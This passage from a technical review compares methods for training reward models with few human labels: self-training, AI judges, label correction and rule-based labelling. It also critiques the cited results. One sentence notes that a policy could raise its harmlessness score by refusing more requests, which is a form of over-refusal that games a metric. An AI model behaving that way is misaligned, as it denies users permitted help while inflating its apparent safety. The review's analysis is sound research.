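The gain carried over to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 directly compared the trained policies' summaries on 1,000 prompts, and a comparison counted as a draw if GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the summaries. The policy trained with best-worst pairs beat both the one trained with all the human labels and one whose extra labels came from a separate AI judge.

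Self-training also improved reward models on two sets of conversations from Anthropic and on UltraFeedback, but the gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, for example, the base model agreed with people on only 66.9% of pairs.

### Cleaner labels, larger gaps or the policy's own responses

Best-worst pairs differ from the original human pairs in three ways that could each explain the gain. The teacher is more likely to label them correctly, the two responses are further apart in quality, and both come from the policy that the reward model will score.

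A simple model shows how closely the first two are linked. If true quality and the teacher's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the teacher is right on 75% of random pairs, about 91% of best-random pairs and more than 99% of best-worst pairs. The gap in the teacher's score also rises, from 1.1 standard deviations to 2.4 and then 4.7.

Pace and colleagues varied k, the number of responses sampled per prompt, and found that two responses made the student worse, while larger numbers improved it. GPT-4's agreement with the labels also rose with k, and eventually exceeded its agreement with the human labels that people were most confident about. Keeping only the best-worst pairs with the highest teacher probability further improved both accuracy and the selected summaries. These results fit the first explanation, but in each case the gap grew along with the accuracy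 of the labels.

The result for best-random pairs is hard to explain by label quality alone. Their labels should be much cleaner than those from naive self-training, yet the student trained on them was less accurate on human pairs, possibly because it only learned to separate excellent summaries from ordinary ones, whereas the human test also includes poor ones.

Larger gaps could help even if every label were correct. For a reward model with one adjustable weight, a human label on a pair with gap g carries information about that weight in proportion to $g^2p(1-p)$, where p is the chance that people choose the better response. This quantity is largest at a gap of about 2.4, where one label carries as much information as 2.2 labels at a gap of 1. To isolate this effect, Pace and colleagues could have reversed best-worst labels at random until they were as unreliable as the naive ones. If the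 student still improved, the improvement could be attributed to the larger gaps.

Using the policy's own responses cannot be enough by itself, because naive self-training also uses them, but it does seem to matter once the labels are good. Pace and colleagues tried dropping the best-worst pairs that the policy was least likely to write. Compared with the confidence filter, this improved the student less on human pairs but led it to pick better summaries.

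The iterated version of the method gave similar results. After each round of reinforcement learning, the new policy wrote fresh summaries, and the latest reward model served as the next teacher. Accuracy on human pairs fell after its earlier gain, while the selected summaries continued to improve according to judge models. Both results can be right, because human pairs are a poor test of how well a reward model ranks a new policy's responses. However, the judge models may also be less reliable on those responses.

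A fourth explanation is that the student was copying a better model. The teacher and the final student both had 72.5% accuracy on the Reddit data. The gains were smaller when the teacher was an ordinary reward model. Copying would still require well-chosen pairs, since the naive version apparently used the same teacher and failed.

The confidence filter succeeded, even though Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering human labels by confidence made their reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that a person's label on a close pair still contains evidence about what people want. The teacher's label on such a pair is mostly a guess, and Pace and colleagues could generate more pairs to replace those they discarded.

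### Three rounds of confident labels

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use a confidence filter instead of searching for the best and worst responses. Their method, SSRM, uses a teacher model to label existing pairs of responses and keeps those on which the teacher's probability is at least 0.8, a much looser threshold than the 0.99 or 0.999 in SURF. A new model then trains on the accepted pairs and the original labelled ones, and becomes the teacher for the next round. Each round restarts from the original language model because a second pass through the data would risk overfitting.

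He and colleagues tested three models of different sizes. For Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, they used a mixture of eight public datasets with 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. Some of these datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain labels from language models, so "labelled" here does not always mean labelled by people. PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, was already a preference model and was trained only on its own labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

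| Model | True labels used | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. With self-training, Llama scored 83.7, the same as when it trained without self-training on four times as many true labels (175,000). He and colleagues chose the smaller labelled set because the larger one left little room for improvement, so a team that already has 175,000 labels should expect a much smaller gain.

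Accuracy in some categories changed much more than the averages did. Gemma's accuracy on reasoning fell from 52% to 41% in the first round, then rose to 68% in the second. Each round trains a new model, and a swing this large suggests that results could vary considerably between runs. PairRM's entire net gain came from safety questions, where its accuracy rose from 40% to 89%. He and colleagues think its original training included few such questions. That would explain why it had room to improve, but it's harder to see how a model that was wrong more often than right could supply the missing labels. It may have been more accurate on the training pairs than on the test.

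He et al. justify the threshold by arguing that training on every pseudo-label would leave the model unchanged. That is true of soft labels, as shown earlier, but SSRM uses hard labels. On the Reddit data, unfiltered hard labels did harm. He et al. report no run without the threshold, so its contribution is unknown.

They do report calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Before self-training, Gemma was underconfident, especially for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. After three rounds, its probabilities were higher and closer to its actual accuracy. Hard labels push probabilities towards 0 and 1, which helps correct an underconfident model. The reward models in LEASE were already overconfident, so hard labels would make their calibration worse.

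He and colleagues also used the reward models' labels to train a policy. They had Gemma label a set of pairs before and after self-training, then trained an unaligned Gemma-2B on each set with DPO. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10. The policy scored 1.41 without training, 1.76 with the earlier labels and 2.29 with the later ones, which is still very weak.

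### Refreshing the reward model on policy samples

SSRM's unlabelled responses come from existing datasets. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (RLP), Lang, Huang and Li (2024) instead retrain the reward model on responses sampled from the policy it was used to train. They start with 10,000 labelled pairs, train a reward model and then a policy, and sample 10 responses from that policy to each of 20,000 new instructions. After retraining the reward model on these responses, they train the policy again from its original starting point.

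RLP measures confidence by how many of the policy's 10 responses mean the same thing. A language model groups the responses, putting two together if each implies the other. If the largest group holds at least half of the responses, RLP takes the highest-scoring response in that group as preferred and a random response from outside it as rejected. Lang and colleagues assume that the most common answer is usually right.

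The policy was LLaMA-7B, and its win rate was how often a simulated annotator preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model. On the 805 instructions in AlpacaFarm, the win rate rose from 46.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 50.2% with RLP. In a separate version of the experiment with human labels and human judges, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. Two other tests showed gains of 3 and 5 points, but they had only 100 and 80 instructions, so each gain amounts to three or four more wins.

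They also measured how often different pseudo-labels agreed with the simulated annotator.

| Source of the new pairs | Agreement with annotator | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compares two of its responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| Reward model compares two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, no filter | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, filtered | 59% | 50.2% |

The win rates rise with label accuracy, which supports the explanation based on cleaner labels. But even the best labels were right only 59% of the time. Naive self-training, in the second row, beat the original policy by about 2 points here, though it gained nothing on the Reddit summaries.

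Another variant adds no preference labels. It trains the reward model to represent two responses to the same instruction similarly while discarding superficial differences. It reached a win rate of 49.1%, achieving two thirds of RLP's improvement. Much of the benefit of training with such weak labels may therefore come from exposing the reward model to the policy's responses, whatever their labels.

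The filter also changes which instructions the reward model is trained on. It accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious" (confidence 0.7) and rejected a request for a short biography of a famous scientist (confidence 0.2). Good responses to an open-ended task can differ completely, so the reward model gets little new training on the kind of writing where human preferences are hardest to predict.

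Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, choose samples in the opposite way. Their method, UGDA, scores each of the policy's responses with three reward models and keeps the half whose scores differ most across the models. To estimate which of these are most useful to the policy, it compares their training gradients with those of held-out examples and keeps the half that align best. GPT-4 then rates the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and the reward models train on its ratings. UGDA can select uncertain cases because the new labels come from GPT-4 rather than the reward models.

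Sun and colleagues compared UGDA with methods that had GPT-4 rate a random quarter of the responses. When the reward models were based on Gemma-2B, UGDA's policy averaged 0.83 for helpfulness, as scored by a larger reward model, against 0.69 for the best alternative. UGDA's reward model matched human preferences on 69.3% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 62.3% to 66.8% for the alternatives.

They repeated the test after reversing 20% of the original preference labels. UGDA's score fell to 0.75 and the same alternative's to 0.57. GPT-4 also compared the policies in this test, but three of its four sets of win, tie and loss percentages exactly match sets from the test with clean labels. That looks like a reporting error, so the comparison adds little.

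### New pairs without new text

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) introduces LENS, a method that creates synthetic preference data without generating new text or using a teacher. A frozen language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress the embedding to 16 numbers and expand it again. LENS adds noise to the compressed version before expanding it, then gives the resulting embedding the original response's label as preferred or rejected. A small reward model then trains on the original and synthetic embeddings.

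They prove that synthetic pairs approximately preserve the original reward gap. The gap can shrink more as the added noise and the autoencoder's error grow, so close pairs are most likely to get the wrong label. The formula for the enlarged dataset adds another risk, because as written it allows a preferred response to one prompt to be paired with a rejected response to another, even though nobody has compared the two.

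The experiments began with 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the choices as a proxy for their true quality. The table shows the results after each method expanded the dataset to eight times its original size.

| Method | HH-RLHF, before and after | Reddit summaries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges its own responses | 1.49, 1.77 | 0.69, 0.95 |
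| Reward model scores its own pairs | 1.49, 1.63 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| Language model ranks responses by likelihood | 1.49, 1.32 | 0.69, 0.62 |
| Text pairs labelled by a well-trained reward model | 1.49, 1.93 | 0.69, 1.23 |
| LENS | 1.43, 2.20 | 0.78, 1.48 |

Self-labelling helped modestly when the model judged or scored the responses, but made results worse when the model ranked them by likelihood. LENS outperformed even a teacher trained on more than 100,000 pairs. Noise alone is unlikely to explain its advantage, because adding noise directly to the embeddings barely changed the HH-RLHF score.

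Tao and colleagues also give a bound for the error of the enlarged reward model. With n original pairs and a dataset m times as large, it is

$$\text{error} \;\le\; C_1\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{mn}} \;+\; \Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\frac{B_0}{n^{p}}$$

The first term is the statistical error, where d is the length of the embedding and 1−δ is the probability that the bound holds. The second is the synthesis bias, the error from training on embeddings that differ from real ones. The constant p is the rate at which the autoencoder improves with more data, and $C_1$ and $B_0$ scale the terms. Increasing m shrinks the first term and increases the second, just as pooling reduces variance and increases bias.

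The first term is too optimistic because it treats all mn pairs as independent, when the synthetic ones are variations on the same n.

There is also a mistake in how Tao and colleagues apply the bound. When m is very large, the bound for the enlarged dataset is below the bound for the original one only if

$$\frac{B_0}{C_1\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)}}\; n^{1/2-p} < 1$$

They estimate $C_1$ as 0.24, $B_0$ as 5.63 and p as 0.26, and conclude that synthesis can help once n exceeds about 66. But p is below one half, so the left-hand side grows with n and the condition holds only when n is below about 66. At n = 1,000, the left-hand side is 1.9, so a very large synthetic dataset would nearly double the bound.

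LENS improved the selected responses at every dataset size tested, from 100 to 50,000 original pairs. These gains are consistent with the bound, which only limits how large the error can be, but the theory does not explain them. The bound also concerns the loss on human pairs, while the experiments measured the quality of the selected responses.

### Errors the teacher makes confidently

He and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial teacher could spread its errors through later rounds, but say that the confidence threshold substantially reduces the problem. The threshold reduces errors made with low confidence, but those the teacher makes confidently can become more common in the filtered data.

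Suppose a teacher is confident but wrong on a particular 5% of pairs, perhaps those in which a fluent response contains a false claim. It mislabels 27% of the remaining pairs. It is confident about 40% of those remaining pairs, and mislabels a tenth of the ones it is confident about. Keeping only the confident labels cuts the overall error rate from 31% to 20%, but it also raises the first group's share of the data from 5% to 12%.

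SSRM's results may include an effect of this kind. RewardBench has a "Chat Hard" category, which He and colleagues describe as favouring simpler responses, while the ordinary chat category favours longer ones. PairRM's accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 53% to 43% over three rounds of training only on its own confident labels. Gemma scored 50% before any preference training, 36% after training on its initial true labels, and 36% after three rounds of self-training. Training Gemma on every true label gave only 37.5%, so its bias came from the labelled data, and self-training preserved it.

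UGDA would also miss such errors if its three reward models all made them, because it sends GPT-4 only the responses they disagree on. RLP has a similar weakness, because a policy that repeats the same false claim in nine of 10 responses gets a confidence of 0.9.

Best-worst selection can pass on a teacher's bias even when the labels are right. Suppose the teacher measures quality perfectly but adds 0.6 to the reward for each standard deviation of length, and length is unrelated to quality. With 64 responses per prompt, the preferred response is truly better in almost every pair, but it is also longer in about 97% of pairs, compared with 67% if the same teacher labels random pairs. In this linear example, the student learns to give length the same weight relative to quality as the teacher does.

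RLP's pairs show a milder version of this pattern, with preferred responses averaging 510 characters and rejected ones 449. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since longer answers can be more complete. People checking the labels on best-worst pairs would agree with nearly all of them, so their checks would not show how much of the difference comes from quality. A team would again need pairs in which the shorter response is better.

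## Experiments with separate AI judges

An AI judge is not trained on the n human labels, so unlike a self-trained teacher, it does not repeat their sampling error. Its errors come from its own training, which may lead it to favour long answers, the response it reads first, or a familiar style.

### AI feedback compared with human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some policies on human labels and others on an AI judge's labels, then asked people to rate the policies' outputs. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest of three versions of a Google language model that is now several generations old. The policies and reward models started from the smallest, PaLM 2 XS.

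The judge gave each response in a pair a probability of being the better one. For summaries and helpful dialogue, it wrote out its reasoning first. For harmless dialogue, the prompt contained two labelled examples instead. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the probabilities. If a judge always picks the second response, each response's average is near one half.

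| Human ratings | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting policy | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting policy | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons on summaries and helpful dialogue, the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels each won about half the time. The starting policy scored 64% on harmlessness, and training on AI labels raised that score twice as much as training on human labels. But raters only marked each response as harmless or harmful, and a policy could raise its score by refusing more requests.

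The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on held-out human preference pairs than those trained on human labels, scoring 74% against 79% for summaries and 68% against 76% for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues also compared two prompts for the judge on summaries, and the prompt that produced the less accurate reward model (74% against 78%) produced the better policy.

Lee and colleagues used a language model's judgements to help choose the final version of every policy. Even the policy trained on human labels therefore received some AI feedback, which makes the comparison less clean.

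They also tested judges of three sizes on summaries.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 74% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 63% | 56% |

Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the labeller had been confident. These pairs are easier, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 72% rate at which the labellers in the summarisation project agreed with each other.

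The less accurate labels from PaLM 2 XS did surprisingly little harm. A policy trained on them beat the starting policy 68% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on labels from PaLM 2 L, and the difference could be due to chance. After adjustment for length, both win rates were 59%.

PaLM 2 XS was more useful without a reward model. When it rated each new response from 1 to 10 during policy training, the trained policy beat the starting policy 74% of the time, or 65% after adjustment for length. The judge probably had a similar bias whether it rated responses directly or labelled data for a reward model, so fitting a reward model to its labels seems to have added substantial error. Some of that error may have come from poor coverage, because the reward model was trained on older responses while the policy kept changing.

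Lee and colleagues also combined AI labels for summaries with the human dataset of about 92,000 comparisons. The policy trained on both beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With that many human labels there was little variance to remove, so the break-even condition would predict no gain. Repeating the test with 1,000 human labels would show whether AI labels help when human ones are scarce.

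*HRLAIF* (2024) found that the AI judge was less accurate on some types of task, which left the reward model poor at recognising correct answers. Its hybrid method makes the labels for those tasks more reliable. Human raters preferred the policies after training with either the basic or the hybrid method, so a policy's overall win rate can improve even when the reward model has this weakness.

### Measured biases

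In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes hard pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The judges agreed with people on 48% of the hard pairs. Averaging over both orders of the answers lowered this to 46%, because position bias had partly masked a bias towards length. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80%. On LLMBar's easy pairs, the median judge scored 89%.

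Order averaging raised average agreement on more ordinary data, from 55% to 58% on HH-RLHF and from 63% to 70% on MT-Bench. These averages include many small models, so a team that picks a strong judge should get higher agreement.

Mukherjee and Sitaram removed most of the length bias by editing the judges' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, but this did not change agreement with human labels. They had more success with a probe, a small classifier trained on human labels to predict the right choice from the activations. Probes agreed with people on 85% of the hard LLMBar pairs, and on 69% after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. On HH-RLHF, where length hardly predicts the human choice, the probes did slightly worse than the judges' order-averaged choices.

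Training a probe is another way to use scarce human labels, but it makes the teacher depend on the human sample again. The probe recommended for practical use has only 41 adjustable parameters, so it should inherit less sampling error than a full reward model fitted to the same labels.

They then trained small policies with DPO on labels from the judge, the probe or the benchmark itself. On hard LLMBar pairs, one policy ranked 46% of held-out pairs correctly when trained on the judge's labels, 79% when trained on the probe's and 83% when trained on the benchmark's. The improvement from the judge's labels to the probe's is large even with only 80 test pairs. However, always choosing the shorter answer scores about as well as the policy trained on the probe's labels, so this policy may mainly have learned to prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, a classifier that sees only length scores 96%,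 the same as policies trained on the benchmark's labels.

A model trained on an AI judge's labels can also inherit a preference for the judge's own writing. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one small judge on labels and explanations from GPT-4 and another on those from the weaker GPT-3.5. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse response.

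| Source of training labels | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Accuracy when GPT-4 wrote the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 18.2% |

The judge trained on GPT-4's labels did slightly better than the one trained on GPT-3.5's labels on the ordinary test, but clearly worse on the test with misleading answers. The judge trained on GPT-3.5's labels also did far worse than chance on that second test, so most of the failures have another cause, perhaps the polish of the misleading answers. When Liu and colleagues kept only examples that both teachers had labelled the same way, the gap narrowed to 5 points. The teachers' explanations therefore seem to pass on some of the bias too. A reward model trained only on labels would not learn from the explanations.

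### DDPO and DIPO

Xia and colleagues use human labels to correct AI ones in both their methods, but most of their experiments have no real AI judge. Instead, they take a dataset of trusted labels, reverse 40% of them at random to imitate an AI judge, and then restore the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. The sentiment task, in which the policy continues film reviews in a positive tone, had 25,000 training prompts, so about 5,000 pairs had trusted labels. A further dialogue experiment uses labels from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with the much larger Qwen3-30B in place of human labellers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

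The table gives win rates for DDPO, which corrects the DPO loss. For sentiment, the comparison is with responses from the starting policy. For the other tasks, it is with reference responses from the dataset, and the policies generated text with little randomness.

| Task | Pooled training | DDPO | Trusted labels on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
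| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue with a real weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO clearly beats pooled training, but Xia and colleagues do not report results for training on the trusted fifth alone. This is a serious omission, because in theory that might have done better than DDPO. At a 40% flip rate, a noisy label carries about 4% of the information of a clean one when the reward gap is near zero, so adding 4n noisy pairs to n trusted ones would increase the total information by only 16%, even with perfect weighting.

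DDPO does not weight the labels perfectly, since it always applies the full correction. With σ² = σ_f² = 1, the covariance C between the two gradients is about 0.2 at the start of training, and the corrected gradient has a variance of

$$\frac{1-2(0.2)+1}{n}+\frac{1}{4n}=\frac{1.85}{n}$$

compared with 1/n for labelled-only training. The judge would need to agree with the trusted labels on more than 75% of pairs for the full correction to help, even with unlimited AI labels. The real weak judge, at 62%, is also below that threshold. DDPO's closeness to the last column may simply mean that a fifth of the labels was nearly enough.

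Pooling does not produce an especially noisy gradient here, so the size of DDPO's lead over pooled training needs another explanation. The most likely one is the scale of the rewards. About 32% of the labels in the pooled dataset are wrong, which shrinks small reward gaps to 36% of their true size. The policy then changes as little as it would if β were almost three times as large. Xia and colleagues used default settings throughout, so lowering β for the pooled baseline might remove much of DDPO's lead.

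DIPO, which corrects an estimated win rate, also beat its pooled counterpart, IPO. The win rate rose from 79.9% to 87.4% on sentiment, from 66.2% to 71.7% on summaries, and from 57.2% to 60.3% on dialogue. But Sampled IPO, an existing method without the correction, had a higher win rate than DIPO in four of the seven comparisons, including 74.6% against 67.8% on more random summaries with a real AI judge. The choice of training algorithm therefore mattered about as much as correcting the labels. DIPO+ beat DIPO every time, but its objective also weakens the KL penalty.

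### VRPO

VRPO is easier to compare with training on human labels alone, because its baseline is ordinary DPO on the same human dataset. Its teacher is the auxiliary preference model described earlier, not an outside judge.

On HH-RLHF dialogues, a GPT model preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on how randomly responses were sampled. Ye and colleagues used a hinge loss for VRPO, but DPO with that loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the loss alone does not explain the gain. VRPO's lead over Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels, was much smaller. VRPO won 64% of those comparisons at the least random setting and 53% at the most random. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of instructions, VRPO and Dr. DPO had length-adjusted win rates of 93.0% and 92.2% against the starting policy.

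Lower variance probably does not account for all of VRPO's lead over DPO. HH-RLHF has about 169,000 pairs, so training on another sample of that size should produce a fairly similar policy. VRPO also trains on new responses, labelled by a more flexible model. Training on those new pairs without the correction would show how much the extra data contributed.

Ye and colleagues also ran a sentiment experiment with a known reward, where the highest possible average was 1. VRPO's average reward was about 0.95 when both the reference policy and the auxiliary model were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was, and below 0.8 when neither was. This pattern fits the claim that VRPO is doubly robust. VRPO also beat DPO on Reddit summaries, but by less than on dialogue. Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller margin mainly to using a reference policy that had not written the training responses.

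### Hand-written rules and the break-even condition

A better test of the break-even condition varies the number of trusted labels while keeping the same kind of teacher. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) did this with simple rules in place of an AI judge. The rules favour, for example, responses that are longer, harder to read or more positive in tone. A program called Snorkel uses the originally labelled pairs to weight the rules' votes, then labels the remaining pairs. Hauptvogel and colleagues then added different numbers of these pseudo-labels, starting with the most confident, and retrained the reward model.

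The table shows F1 scores on held-out pairs. F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives. People labelled HH-RLHF and MT-Bench, while GPT-4 labelled both versions of UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Original labels | Original labels alone | Best result with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
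| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | 1,146 | 65.1 | More than 68 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

Gains generally shrank as the number of original labels increased, as the theory predicts. The best results somewhat overstate the benefit, because Hauptvogel and colleagues chose them by comparing many runs on the evaluation set.

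The UltraFeedback results with original scores also allow a rough numerical check of the break-even condition. With 2,419 original labels, pooling helped until there were about 5,500 pseudo-labels. If both kinds of label are equally noisy, the condition becomes b² = v(1/n + 1/N), which gives b²/v of about 0.0006. With the same bias, any number of pseudo-labels would help at n = 968, but pooling would help only up to about 2,600 pseudo-labels at n = 4,828. In the experiment, every amount did help with 968 original labels, while with 4,828 pooling helped only up to about 1,500 pseudo-labels.

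The results on the rescored version of UltraFeedback do not fit as well. Pooling stopped helping at about 530 pseudo-labels when there were 1,146 original labels, but at about 2,670 pseudo-labels when there were 5,726 original labels. Snorkel's weights also come from the original labels, so its errors may have been larger when there were fewer original labels. Confidence filtering complicates both checks because the later pseudo-labels are less reliable than the first.

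The MT-Bench gain is the largest in the table, but it comes from only 386 test pairs. Unlike the other results, it also involved newly generated responses, so it may partly reflect the extra text. The length rule alone was right on 70% of the MT-Bench pairs where it gave an answer, and combining all the rules did not improve on that. A reward model could therefore score well on this test by learning to prefer longer responses. Hauptvogel and colleagues did not train any policies, so it is unclear whether the gain would have led to better responses or just longer ones.

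Some of the rules' mistakes are obvious. When a user asked what year Nebraska joined the union, Snorkel ranked the response "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

### Curation and routing

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses people to guide AI judges at a much larger scale. It describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, and eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. In the first of two curation stages, people oversee quality and AI judges extend the curation to more pairs. At the time, the largest model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best existing 70-billion-parameter model on average.

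These results are strong evidence that machine labels are useful beyond small experiments. They do not show how much of the improvement came from curation, because the older reward models also differed in their data and training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that its curated mixture outperforms existing preference datasets, but those datasets contain different prompts and responses. The most direct test of curation would be to train the same model separately on equal numbers of curated and uncurated pairs from the same source. Repeating the comparison with all the uncurated pairs would then show whether quantity can make up for quality.

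Another way to combine people and judges is routing, in which people label only the pairs a judge is likely to get wrong. ROVED does something similar with robot clips. For text, those pairs are hard to find. On the hard LLMBar pairs, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the margin of a judge's choice was worse than chance at predicting whether the choice was right. This supports the earlier warning against sending people only the pairs a judge is unsure about. The probe's confidence was a much better predictor, but training the probe requires human labels first.

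A fair test of routing would give each method the same number of human labels, counting those used to train the probe. One method could use human labels for a random sample of pairs, and the other for the pairs with low probe confidence. Both would use the judge to label the remaining pairs, and the test would compare the resulting policies with those trained only on the human-labelled pairs. Xia and colleagues' experiments come close to the first arrangement, since they choose the trusted pairs at random, but they never test a targeted choice.

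### Judges that score their own kind of label

Many of these experiments use a language model to supply the trusted labels, score the policy, or both.

| Experiment | Trusted labels | Machine labels | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People | PaLM 2 | People |
| DDPO, sentiment | GPT-4o-mini | Trusted labels with random flips | Sentiment classifier |
| DDPO, summaries and dialogue | People | Trusted labels with random flips | GPT-4o-mini |
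| DDPO, weak judge | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B |
| DIPO, summaries and dialogue | Qwen3-1.7B | Trusted labels with random flips | Qwen3-1.7B |
| DIPO, weak judge | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
| VRPO, sentiment | Simulated from a classifier's scores | Auxiliary model | The same classifier |
| VRPO, summaries and dialogue | People | Auxiliary model | GPT models |

When one model provides both the trusted labels and the final score, the experiment can test whether a method recovers that model's preferences, but not whether people would prefer the result. This is especially clear in Xia and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen3-1.7B is the weak judge in one and stands in for people in another, with Qwen3-30B taking the opposite role each time.

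A bias that the judge and the scorer share causes more trouble. Suppose a cheap judge overrates a long answer by 1, and the scorer, a more expensive model that stands in for people, overrates it by 0.8. The correction removes the 0.2 difference and leaves 0.8 in the reward. The scorer then gives the policy's long answers high scores, so the remaining bias appears as an improvement in the results.

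The sentiment experiments avoid part of this problem. DDPO's labels came from GPT-4o-mini and its scores from a separate classifier, so its gain over pooled training does not depend on one model doing both. VRPO's classifier defined the true reward in a simulation, so it was legitimate to use it again for the final score. Both tasks are much narrower than judging a helpful answer. Human raters scored the policies in *HRLAIF* and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but only Lee and colleagues had people rate a policy trained on pooled human and AI labels. That policy did no better than the one trained on human labels alone.
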